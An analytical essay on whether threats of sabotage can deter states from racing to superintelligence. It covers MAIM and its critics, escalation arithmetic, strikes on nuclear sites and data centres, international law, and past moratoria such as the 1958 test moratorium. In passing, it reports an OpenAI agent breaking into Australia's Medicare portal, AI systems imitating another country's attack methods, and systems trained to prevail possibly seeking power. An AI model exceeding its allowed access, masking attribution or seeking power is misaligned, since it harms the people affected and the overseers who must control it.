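*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they need not depend on spies. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to an act it can't see, and it can't see the act without the inspections the threat is supposed to win. A state could instead threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, unless its rival allowed inspections, but MIRI calls this unprecedented. States would have good reason to resist such blackmail, and a state that won inspections this way would need to be very suspicious of what its inspectors were shown.

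Hendrycks and Khoja describe a more gradual process. States would begin by spying on poorly protected companies and watching enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat, both of which they can already do alone. That would be enough to support a vague threat of sabotage. The threat would bring some transparency, which would support a more precise threat.

This could work if a state used its early, unreliable evidence to demand an inspection instead of launching an attack. In the last example, a flagged project had a 32% chance of being a real bid. If 90% of real bidders but only 20% of the others would refuse an inspection, a refusal would raise that chance to 68%. If half of the harmless projects would also refuse, to protect commercial or military secrets, a refusal would raise it only to 46%. Inspections that can check how a data centre is used without exposing those secrets would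 therefore make a refusal much more informative. So the circle is less vicious than MIRI suggests, but escaping it depends on governments being willing to demand an inspection before they attack, and on having time to wait for the result.

### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that modern AI development is fairly easy to disrupt. It relies on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against such disruption would take time and money and put it at a disadvantage against less protected competitors.

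MIRI accepts that sabotage could delay a project but doubts that it could stop one. Developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Attacks on hardware rarely reach all of it, especially if it is spread over many sites and owned by several organisations. Even Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In two tabletop exercises about the race to superintelligence, the teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. MIRI's analyst had never seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missiles halted AI development. Such games are useful for showing what their players and designers find plausible, but they are a weak test of the technology.

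A delay could still be valuable if states used it to negotiate. Suppose two states are each three years from superintelligence and sabotage doubles the time each needs. They gain three years to reach an agreement. If they don't reach one, they face the same problem as before, but with less trust in each other and better-protected projects.

As projects become harder to infiltrate, states could also lose the milder options for sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence might then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. The comment defending MAIM suggests that states could prevent this by threatening to attack any large underground data centre while it is being built. The threat would then apply long before anyone could know what the site was for.

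Wildeford and Delaney also think that nobody would know whom to blame, because an advanced AI system could imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage stops a project whoever carries it out, so the risk of it can deter a state that would never learn who was responsible. They are right about sabotage that is meant only to stop a project. But they also want early acts of sabotage to communicate "rising discomfort", and a government that can't tell who damaged its computers, or that blames faulty equipment, won't get the message. For the warning to work, the saboteur has to reveal itself, which invites retaliation.

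### Whether a state would carry out the threat

A state that could sabotage a rival's AI project might still hold back for fear of retaliation. In 2018, the first Trump administration declared in a review of nuclear policy that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that if China believes this, it may prefer the risks of American superintelligence to those of sabotage. The United States could go further and counter MAIM by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its projects and concealing their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. According to the comment in MAIM's defence, a promise of retaliation might indeed work, but the strategy is destabilising.

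Suppose that China thinks an American project has a 30% chance of leading to domination, which would be a loss of 100 for China, and that sabotage would stop the project 60% of the time. Sabotage then reduces China's expected loss by 18. If a war would be a loss of 500, sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of starting one is below 3.6%. If China were certain that the project would otherwise lead to domination, sabotage would reduce its expected loss by 60, and it could accept up to a 12% chance of war. A threat of sabotage therefore becomes more credible as the danger becomes more obvious, but by then it may be too late for sabotage to work.

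Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view by looking at history. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think either country might take a similar risk to prevent a decisive shift in power, especially if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

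Running a large AI project is also normal and legal today, while attacking a data centre is not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. They argue that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that once officials understand superintelligence, they will see an attempt to monopolise it as the real aggression. Rehman and his colleagues had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja think that description fits the bid for dominance and that sabotage is self-defence. However, rival governments are unlikely to agree on which act is aggressive and which is defensive. The government with the leading project would presumably call its project defensive, as many American officials already do.

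### Whether the target would give way

Even a credible threat of sabotage fails to deter a rival that cares enough about winning. MIRI argues this from the paper's own description of the stakes. If the winner can dominate the world and the loser faces subjugation or destruction, a delay is a minor setback, so the threatening state would probably have to resort to punishment, which MIRI considers much more likely to escalate than denial. When MAIM's defenders make superintelligence sound more frightening, they better explain why a state would sabotage its rival, but they make it harder to explain why the rival would stop.

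Caution might make the threat of sabotage a better deterrent. In the first example, trying to build superintelligence was worth 35 on average when sabotage worked 60% of the time. A cautious government might still decline a gamble it would probably lose, especially if losing meant wasting an enormous investment and provoking a crisis. MIRI acknowledges this, but also suggests that fear could have the opposite effect and make leaders take risks they would normally avoid. Neither government is content with second place, so each has a reason to gamble.

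Threats might also fail for domestic reasons. Wildeford and Delaney expect an American president who slowed AI development under Chinese pressure to face accusations of giving in to blackmail. The president might also struggle to comply, since private companies do most of the development. MIRI adds that a government might let its companies press on because it feared losing the country's lead if it interfered. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state would continue regardless of the consequences once it expected a firm response. They may be right about governments that have considered the matter carefully, but a company could start an intelligence recursion before its government had done so.

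### Red lines at chips and computing power

MIRI would prefer states to draw red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computers in large data centres. States would then be deterring the development of advanced AI altogether, instead of trying to interrupt it near the end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a similar proposal in *Time* in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it.

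An earlier line would be easier to see and would leave more time to respond. Inspectors would only have to establish that a forbidden data centre existed, not what its models could do or what its owners intended. Mistaking a cloud service for a bid for superintelligence would matter less, because the line would apply to either if it were large enough.

MIRI admits that the restriction in its version of MAIM would delay other benefits of advanced AI, which is the main drawback of that version. The same data centres could be helping to develop drugs or design batteries. The original version would have let most of this work continue, which is an important part of its appeal. Countries that expect large benefits from AI would have more reason to reject MIRI's version, and more to gain from breaking it.

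Better algorithms would also gradually weaken a limit on computing power. Suppose the limit allows a project one eighth of the computing power that superintelligence would need, and better algorithms halve that requirement every year. After three years, a project could build superintelligence without exceeding the limit. DeepSeek's success with fewer resources suggests that states would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research too.

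An early line is also harder to defend with force, because an attack on a data centre years before it could do any harm would look even less like self-defence than an attack to stop a recursion. MIRI's version probably improves the red line but weakens the threat, unless the states have agreed to the restriction beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja leave room for earlier lines but think states would need verification before they could enforce them.

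### Resilience instead of vulnerability

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have adopted MAIM or a similar threat as policy. The most prominent proposal of 2026 came from Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Stokes proposes that if China were ahead in developing AGI, the United States should consider sabotaging Chinese systems through infiltration or cyberattacks, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents this as a call for air strikes, but in the passages it quotes, Stokes describes missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option. Unlike MAIM, his proposal does not have the United States accept that China could do the same to American projects.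 Trump's insistence that America leads in AI and will continue to do so is hard to reconcile with accepting that vulnerability.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making sabotage less attractive by making the US AI industry more resilient. They expect this to deter conflict without interrupting American progress. Mueller was one of MAIM's original critics at RAND. In the earlier example, if better protection cut the chance of successful sabotage from 60% to 10%, an attempt would reduce China's expected loss by only 3, so China would attempt it only if the chance of war were below 0.6%.

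Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a rival would see such protection as a drastic escalation. It reduces the temptation to attack, but it also takes away a rival's means of stopping a recursion that threatens everyone. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The combination makes sense because a state that can no longer sabotage its rival's project needs another reason to believe the project won't be used against it. A government that adopted only resilience would be better protected in a race, but its rivals would have less reason to think it wanted to avoid one.

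## How threats and preventive attacks escalate

A war over an AI project would hurt both sides, so some bargain should leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight anyway. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies two of his answers to superintelligence. One is that each state knows its own strength and determination better than its rival does, and has reason to exaggerate both. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same fighter planes over a parade twice to make its fleet look larger. Governments can see a rival's data centres more easily than they can tell what its models can do, so they may misjudge each other and fail to agree on terms.

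The essay gives more weight to Fearon's other answer, the commitment problem. A state can't bind itself to keep a bargain once it is strong enough to break it. Suppose two states are dividing influence worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, but whoever wins, each would lose 20 from the fighting itself, so each can expect 30 from going to war. Both would do better with a deal that gave 60 to the leader in AI and 40 to the laggard. But if the leader then built a superintelligence that gave it a 95% chance of winning, the laggard could no longer gain by fighting, and the leader would no longer need to give it 40. The laggard can foresee this and may prefer to fight now for 30, even if the leader sincerely promises to keep the deal.

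Powell (2006) finds that preventive and pre-emptive attacks share the same basic mechanism, a large, rapid shift in power that no promise can offset. A preventive attack aims to stop a threat before it matures, while a pre-emptive attack hits an enemy who is about to strike. An attack on an unfinished superintelligence would be preventive, although the essay calls it pre-emptive.

The essay suggests that a state could try to make its promises more believable through better lie detection for leaders, or with a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country disempower others. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that such a system would also have to block attempts to build a successor without the same safeguard. The laggard would still have to confirm that the system it inspected was the real one and that nobody could retrain it afterwards.

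### When attacking now looks better than waiting

A frightened government can usually wait, learn more about its rival's project and attack later if the danger proves real. Waiting has a price if a later attack is less likely to work. Let *p* be the chance that the project is dangerous and *L* the loss if a dangerous project succeeds. An attack stops the project with probability *s*₁ now and *s*₂ later, and costs *C* on average, including the risk of war. Attacking now costs *C* + *p*(1 − *s*₁)*L*. If waiting reveals whether the project is dangerous, and a later attack would still be worth its cost, then waiting costs *p*(*C* + (1 − *s*₂)*L*), because the government attacks only when it needs to. Attacking now is better if

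*p*(*s*₁ − *s*₂)*L* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

The left side is the expected loss from waiting until an attack is less likely to work. The right side is the expected loss from attacking a project that would have turned out to be harmless. In the first row of this illustrative table, *p* is 30%, *L* is 100, *C* is 15, and an attack has a 60% chance of working now and a 40% chance later. Each other row changes one of these values.

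| What changes | Price of a closing window | Expected cost of a needless attack | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 10.5 | Wait |
| A later attack works only 20% of the time | 12 | 10.5 | Attack now |
| The project is 50% likely to be dangerous | 10 | 7.5 | Attack now |
| The loss is 200 | 12 | 10.5 | Attack now |
| An attack costs 30 | 6 | 21 | Wait |

A modest change in any of the first three inputs is enough to make a government attack when it would otherwise have waited. The government also has to guess all of them, and its guesses are less accurate when a rival hides its work.

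Diplomacy can reverse the result just as easily. In the second row, the total loss is 27 from attacking now and 28.5 from waiting, so waiting is better if it brings more than about a 5% chance of an agreement that removes the danger. If the project is also 50% likely to be dangerous, that chance has to be above 26%.

The inequality also implies that making AI projects more resilient, as some strategists recommend, can be dangerous. Suppose a state announces that it will move its computers underground, which will cut the chance of a successful attack to 10%. Its rival would no longer find it worthwhile to attack after the move. The rival can expect to lose 30 if it does nothing, but only 27 if it attacks before the move. The plan to protect the computers could therefore provoke an attack before the work is finished.

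### From sabotage to open attack

Delaney lists six measures that China might take against an American project, in ascending order of severity: cyberattacks, unattributed sabotage, frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the United States. He thinks it 70% likely that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives Chinese attacks a 60% chance of delaying American development by at least six months, and if they succeed in that, he thinks it 60% likely that the United States backs down. Multiplied together, these guesses give about a 25% chance that the threat or use of sabotage slows AI development in the way proponents of sabotage predict. They also imply about a 17% chance that China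 attacks effectively and the United States does not back down.

Starting with mild sabotage is supposed to give the target time to back down, but it can also start a fight that neither side planned, because each may see itself as responding to the other's provocation. If the leader automates its research a little at a time and its rival answers with slightly bolder sabotage each time, neither reaches an obvious place to stop. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest avoiding large jumps between responses and making clear that any strike would hit data centres and not cities.

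Mistaken blame could lead to an exchange of attacks that no state decided to start. If the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had broken into a Chinese government website instead, China could easily have taken the accident for an American attack. Physical sabotage can be just as ambiguous. Some claimed that Russia had commissioned an attempted arson at a data centre in Vilnius in October 2026, but the intended target was more likely Starlink equipment, according to CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026).

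Each act of sabotage also tends to leave fewer options for the next. Barnett and Scher ask whether the number of workable methods might fall to zero as states use them and their targets strengthen their defences. If a state had four covert methods, each of which worked once and delayed its rival by six months, it would gain two years and then have to choose between giving up and attacking openly. To preserve the milder options, projects would need security strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough to let rival governments in.

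Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that relying on missile strikes alone would be unstable. In their example, a government wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system at a particular site, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work, and fires missiles at the site. They think deterrence could gain time for safety research and diplomacy but couldn't halt AI for good, because better chips and algorithms would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. Deterrence also requires both governments to believe in it beforehand, since a leader who doesn't expect an attack has no reason to hold back. States might also train their AI systems to prevail over an adversary, which could encourage the systems to seek power for themselves.

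Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because an open race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they can't tell which of the two would raise it more. Their judgement is fair, but it makes deterrence a poor substitute for an agreement and at best a way to gain time to reach one.

The tabletop exercises mentioned in the previous section, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, are slightly more reassuring about escalation than about sabotage. Mutual sabotage in these games slowed both sides without stopping them, and David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of sabotage threats, considers this pattern stable. He admits that the games are "obviously a limited sample", and MIRI notes that the critique gives his own views. He doesn't report how many games he saw or how often they ended in war. The organisers of such games typically decide how well an attack works,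 and no player risks losing a city. The exercises therefore provide almost no evidence that real governments would keep mutual sabotage limited.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have attacked each other's nuclear programmes several times, and these attacks provide better evidence. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. Israel attacked then partly because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over the city. Iraq never rebuilt Osirak and did not have a nuclear bomb when it went to war with the United States and its allies in 1991. It did not strike back at Israel at the time because it was already fighting Iran. But it began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war.

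Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb. French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to divert material from Osirak, and some historians think the bombing turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Others point out that Saddam Hussein already wanted nuclear weapons and lost his most direct route to plutonium. Either way, Iraq replaced the destroyed reactor, which outsiders could watch, with a programme hidden from them.

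The Stuxnet attack of 2009 and 2010 was much less provocative. Iran replaced the roughly 1,000 centrifuges it lost within months, and its total output of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Iran did not respond with force, but it invested heavily in its own cyber capabilities. American officials blame Iran for attacks on American banks and for a 2012 attack that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. It is unclear how far these were revenge for Stuxnet. Most experts think the United States and Israel built the worm together, but neither has officially admitted responsibility.

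The attacks of June 2025 were far more destructive. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists and senior officers, and the United States then bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and struck the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel for twelve days and at an American air base in Qatar, then suspended its cooperation with international inspectors. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. In an early assessment that was leaked, American intelligence estimated that the attacks had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and afterwards inspectors couldn't verify where it was.

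The ceasefire lasted about eight months. In late February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). The second war suggests that a state that tries to stop a programme by force may have to fight again, though the war had other causes as well and doesn't prove that the first attack failed.

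All three attacks probably delayed work at the facilities they hit, and all left the target with less reason to cooperate with inspectors. None of the targets could threaten the attacker with nuclear weapons, which probably made escalation easier to control than it would be between the United States and China. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it. A finished AI model is also much easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium, because its developer can keep copies in several countries. Bombing a data centre could stop a training run or reduce the computing power available to run a model, but it couldn't reliably destroy the model.

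### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted about 60 cloud services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon, and the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

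Russia and Ukraine then began to exchange attacks on data centres. A Russian attack on 23 September damaged a data centre in Kyiv and disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. Between 8 and 18 October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the internet company Yandex, another belonging to the social media company VK, and one that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. A pro-war Russian blogger quoted in Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026) said that both countries had treated data centres as an informal red line until Moscow crossed it. But Russian missiles had already hit Ukrainian government data centres in 2022, so the line can't have been very firm. According to CEOBS, a conservative count had reached 27 attacks on data centres across all conflicts by 17 October.

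Ukraine's retaliation doesn't seem to have deterred Russia. On 2 December, Russian drones hit a data centre in Dnipro that the Russian defence ministry said was processing intelligence and satellite images for Ukraine's army, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). The ministry had made similar claims about earlier targets, and Ukraine's foreign minister replied in September that the networks are civilian infrastructure and carry warnings of incoming missiles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. Governments would probably have the same argument about any large AI data centre, because one building can serve both hospitals and an army.

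No government is known to have attacked a data centre to stop a bid for superintelligence. The closest case is Ukraine's strike on Sberbank, reported in CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026). But Ukraine was already at war and was retaliating for attacks on its own sites. Delaney expects Chinese attacks on American data centres would also seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

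It is easier to draw lessons for AI from the strikes' physical effects. The three Yandex sites housed supercomputers with American chips that Russia can't easily replace, so the strikes will probably set back Russian AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. They will hardly affect the global race, because Russia is already years behind. In September, Amazon stopped trying to recover data stored only at two of the damaged Gulf sites, but most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups. An AI developer could also back up its models, but replacing tens of thousands of chips would be much harder.

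Attacks also drive companies to move. Russian firms have looked for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. If AI developers moved abroad, the attacker might next have to strike a country that had no part in the dispute, as Iran did when it struck an American company in the Gulf.

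### What international law permits

International law gives states little support for sabotaging a rival's AI project and even less for bombing it. The main rules on responding to another state's misconduct are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat much of their content as binding custom, although the Articles are not a treaty. They allow countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state uses to make another state stop breaking its obligations.

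Under international law, a state may take countermeasures only against a state that has already broken international law, and if it misjudges this, it breaks the law itself. It must normally first ask the other state to comply and offer to negotiate. The countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, reversible as far as possible, and aimed at compliance instead of punishment. They must end when the other state complies, and they can't involve the threat or use of force.

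Missile strikes therefore can't be countermeasures. Temporarily blocking a project's access to foreign computers might qualify, but permanently deleting its models would be much harder to justify. Covert sabotage is also hard to reconcile with the duty to give notice, although some governments, including Britain's, think that duty doesn't always apply to cyber operations. Lawyers generally judge whether a cyberattack counts as force by its scale and effects. Many would say Stuxnet counted as force because it destroyed machines, but that slowing a training run would not. Export controls don't usually need to be justified as countermeasures, since a state is free to refuse trade unless it has promised otherwise.

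Self-defence is the main legal ground on which a state may use force alone. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises the right "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an imminent attack, but few accept it against a threat that may mature years later. Israel claimed that destroying Osirak was self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Some governments now also treat an expected attack as imminent if they have reached the last opportunity to stop it. A state running out of time to stop a rival's AI project might rely on that reading, but it would still need evidence that the rival intended to attack, and building a powerful AI is not enough to show that.

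The UN Charter forbids threatening unlawful force as well as using it, so publicly promising to bomb a rival's data centre could itself be illegal. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace even if nobody has broken a rule, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution aimed at their own projects.

### Whether deploying risky AI is a wrong

No general treaty forbids a state to train or deploy a dangerous AI system, so a state that wanted to take countermeasures would have to show a breach of an older rule. The best candidate is a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities on its territory don't cause significant harm abroad. Arbitrators applied a version of this duty in 1941 to fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged farms in the United States, and the International Court of Justice applied it to greenhouse gases in 2025. Extending it to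 AI would be reasonable, but no international court has done so yet, and the leading cases mostly concern pollution and other physical harm.

Even then, a risky deployment would not always break the rule. A state that required serious testing and safeguards might have taken reasonable care even if the system later caused a disaster. A government that knowingly let a company ignore warnings would have a weaker defence. A company's acts don't normally count as the state's unless the state directs or controls them. The break-in at the Australian website, for example, was not automatically a wrong by the United States, though a failure by the US government to take reasonable care might be.

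The larger problem is that, under the 2001 Articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. Before then, a state can breach a duty to assess risks or warn its neighbours, but it is unsettled whether such duties cover AI. If the event is the loss of control over a superintelligence, a right to respond afterwards is useless.

A threatened state could instead plead necessity, which doesn't require the other state to have committed a wrong first. The danger must be grave and imminent, and the act must be the only way to avert it and must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Crippling a rival's most important AI project would probably fail the last test, and the plea can't excuse aggression. A treaty restricting training would solve the timing problem, because a violation would be a wrong from the day it began. Other parties could then respond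 before the system was finished, although their countermeasures would still have to stop short of force.

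## How earlier moratoria fared when one party could act alone

Governments and scientists have promised before to hold back from dangerous technologies, sometimes by treaty and sometimes only in a public statement. Five of these attempts bear on AI: the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, the informal ban on editing the genes of future children, and the efforts to hold off solar geoengineering. Each time, somebody could go ahead without permission. The cases are worth comparing on who that was, what they stood to gain, how others would find out, what the others then did, and whether the restraint survived.

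### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*), and public alarm about the fallout grew. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the other two did the same, while all three negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They hurried through some last tests that autumn. The Soviet Union was still testing a week after the talks began, as Eisenhower complained in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). All three then stopped testing for almost three years.

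Very little bound the parties to the voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing. The American commitment lapsed at the end of 1959, when Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union had pledged in August 1959 not to test unless the Western powers did, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*. The New Zealand Press Association's *French Bomb* reported that France, which was building its first bomb, said the next day that it did not consider itself bound. France began testing in the Sahara in February 1960, but the moratorium lasted another year and a half. France was so far behind that its tests did not threaten either superpower's position, although Moscow Radio later claimed that the Americans had used them to collect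 data, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *New Russian Test Biggest Yet*.

Khrushchev decided in July 1961 to resume nuclear testing, and among those he told at the Kremlin, only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. The Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a secret American intelligence estimate, gives two main reasons for the decision: Soviet weapons designers had a growing list of things to test, above all for missile defence, and Khrushchev wanted to look tough in the crisis over Berlin. The estimate also suggests that Soviet leaders had expected the Americans to resume first that spring, which would have let the Soviet Union test without taking the blame. This was guesswork about Soviet thinking, but the expectation would have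 been reasonable, since the Pentagon had pressed for tests throughout the moratorium.

The Soviet Union announced its decision to resume testing on 30 August and carried out more than 40 tests in about two months, including one of 58 megatons. Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume on 5 September (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961), but left open for four more days an offer to end all tests that produced fallout. Britain also resumed testing, with great reluctance and mainly to support the United States, according to Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*.

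Khrushchev could hardly have been surprised, since he had said in 1960 that a country that broke the moratorium would force others to do the same. In the repeated game described earlier, the threat of ending cooperation deters cheating only if the cheater gains too little before the other side reacts. Here the Soviet Union gained a good deal, because the moratorium covered explosions but not preparations. In his March 1962 speech, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret for many months, while the United States could not keep its best scientists and laboratories on standby for tests that might never happen. He was justifying his own decision to resume atmospheric tests, which did not begin until late April, but the intelligence estimate also mentions months of work at the Soviet test site.

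Kennedy vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium", and Britain likewise ruled out an "uncontrolled" one, according to Hansard (1962). The collapse therefore made the next agreement harder to reach. The two sides disagreed over inspections to check for underground tests, which can look like earthquakes. By the end of 1962, Khrushchev seemed open to two or three inspections a year and Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five, but they never agreed on a number. Instead, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The three signatories gave up relatively little, since they could keep testing underground, and Burr and Montford write that the treaty made such tests routine. France and China ignored it and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

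### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969, the United States announced it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, without waiting for anyone else. Britain then proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

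A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven plants, with a combined capacity of thousands of tons, were kept ready to start making biological agents within a year of an order. The expansion was partly meant to use new molecular genetics to make germs that could resist antibiotics and evade vaccines.

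In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued about the cause for more than a decade. The clearest evidence came only in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close its biological weapons programme. Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it, but he kept the same officers in their jobs, and talks on access to the sites broke down. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

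It is unclear what the Soviet Union gained from its biological weapons programme. Its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of biological warheads on intercontinental missiles. He attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, military officers and arms-industry officials, and adds that the military habitually lied to the Politburo. The programme may have benefited the people who ran it more than it benefited their country. Models that treat each state as a single player leave out this possibility.

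The United States kept its word about the same weapon under the same treaty, also without inspections, so unverified restraint does not always fail. American agencies even gave Moscow a reason to doubt that restraint by sending false messages through a double agent saying that the programme was continuing. Leitenberg concludes that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision. American officials had come to think that a country with nuclear weapons did not need biological ones, and that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help poorer countries. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, but the two governments behaved differently because they disagreed about how valuable biological weapons were.

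### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA technology joins genes from different organisms. In 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that might cause cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A worried colleague telephoned him to object. Berg dismissed the objection at first but later abandoned the experiment. The methods spread, and in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated".

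Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and protective clothing. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal.

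Any well-equipped laboratory could have broken the pause, but it would have gained little by doing so. The pause lasted about seven months and left most of the field's experiments open. A scientist who cheated would get no credit without publishing, and publishing would reveal the cheating. The NIH paid for the vast majority of the American work and could withhold its money. Scientists also had a selfish reason to hold back. They feared that a public debate would lead to "crippling restrictions", as Berg later put it in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*. However, at an earlier meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that people trying to control cancer ought to accept some risk, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

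The pause can be called "universally observed" only for research done in the open. The Soviet military wanted to use the new genetics to make, among other things, antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which the first part of the pause covered. Nobody has shown that Soviet laboratories did these experiments during those seven months, but the scientists at Asilomar could not have ruled it out. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points out that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent from the meeting and could have helped the others understand that threat.

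### Editing the genes of future children

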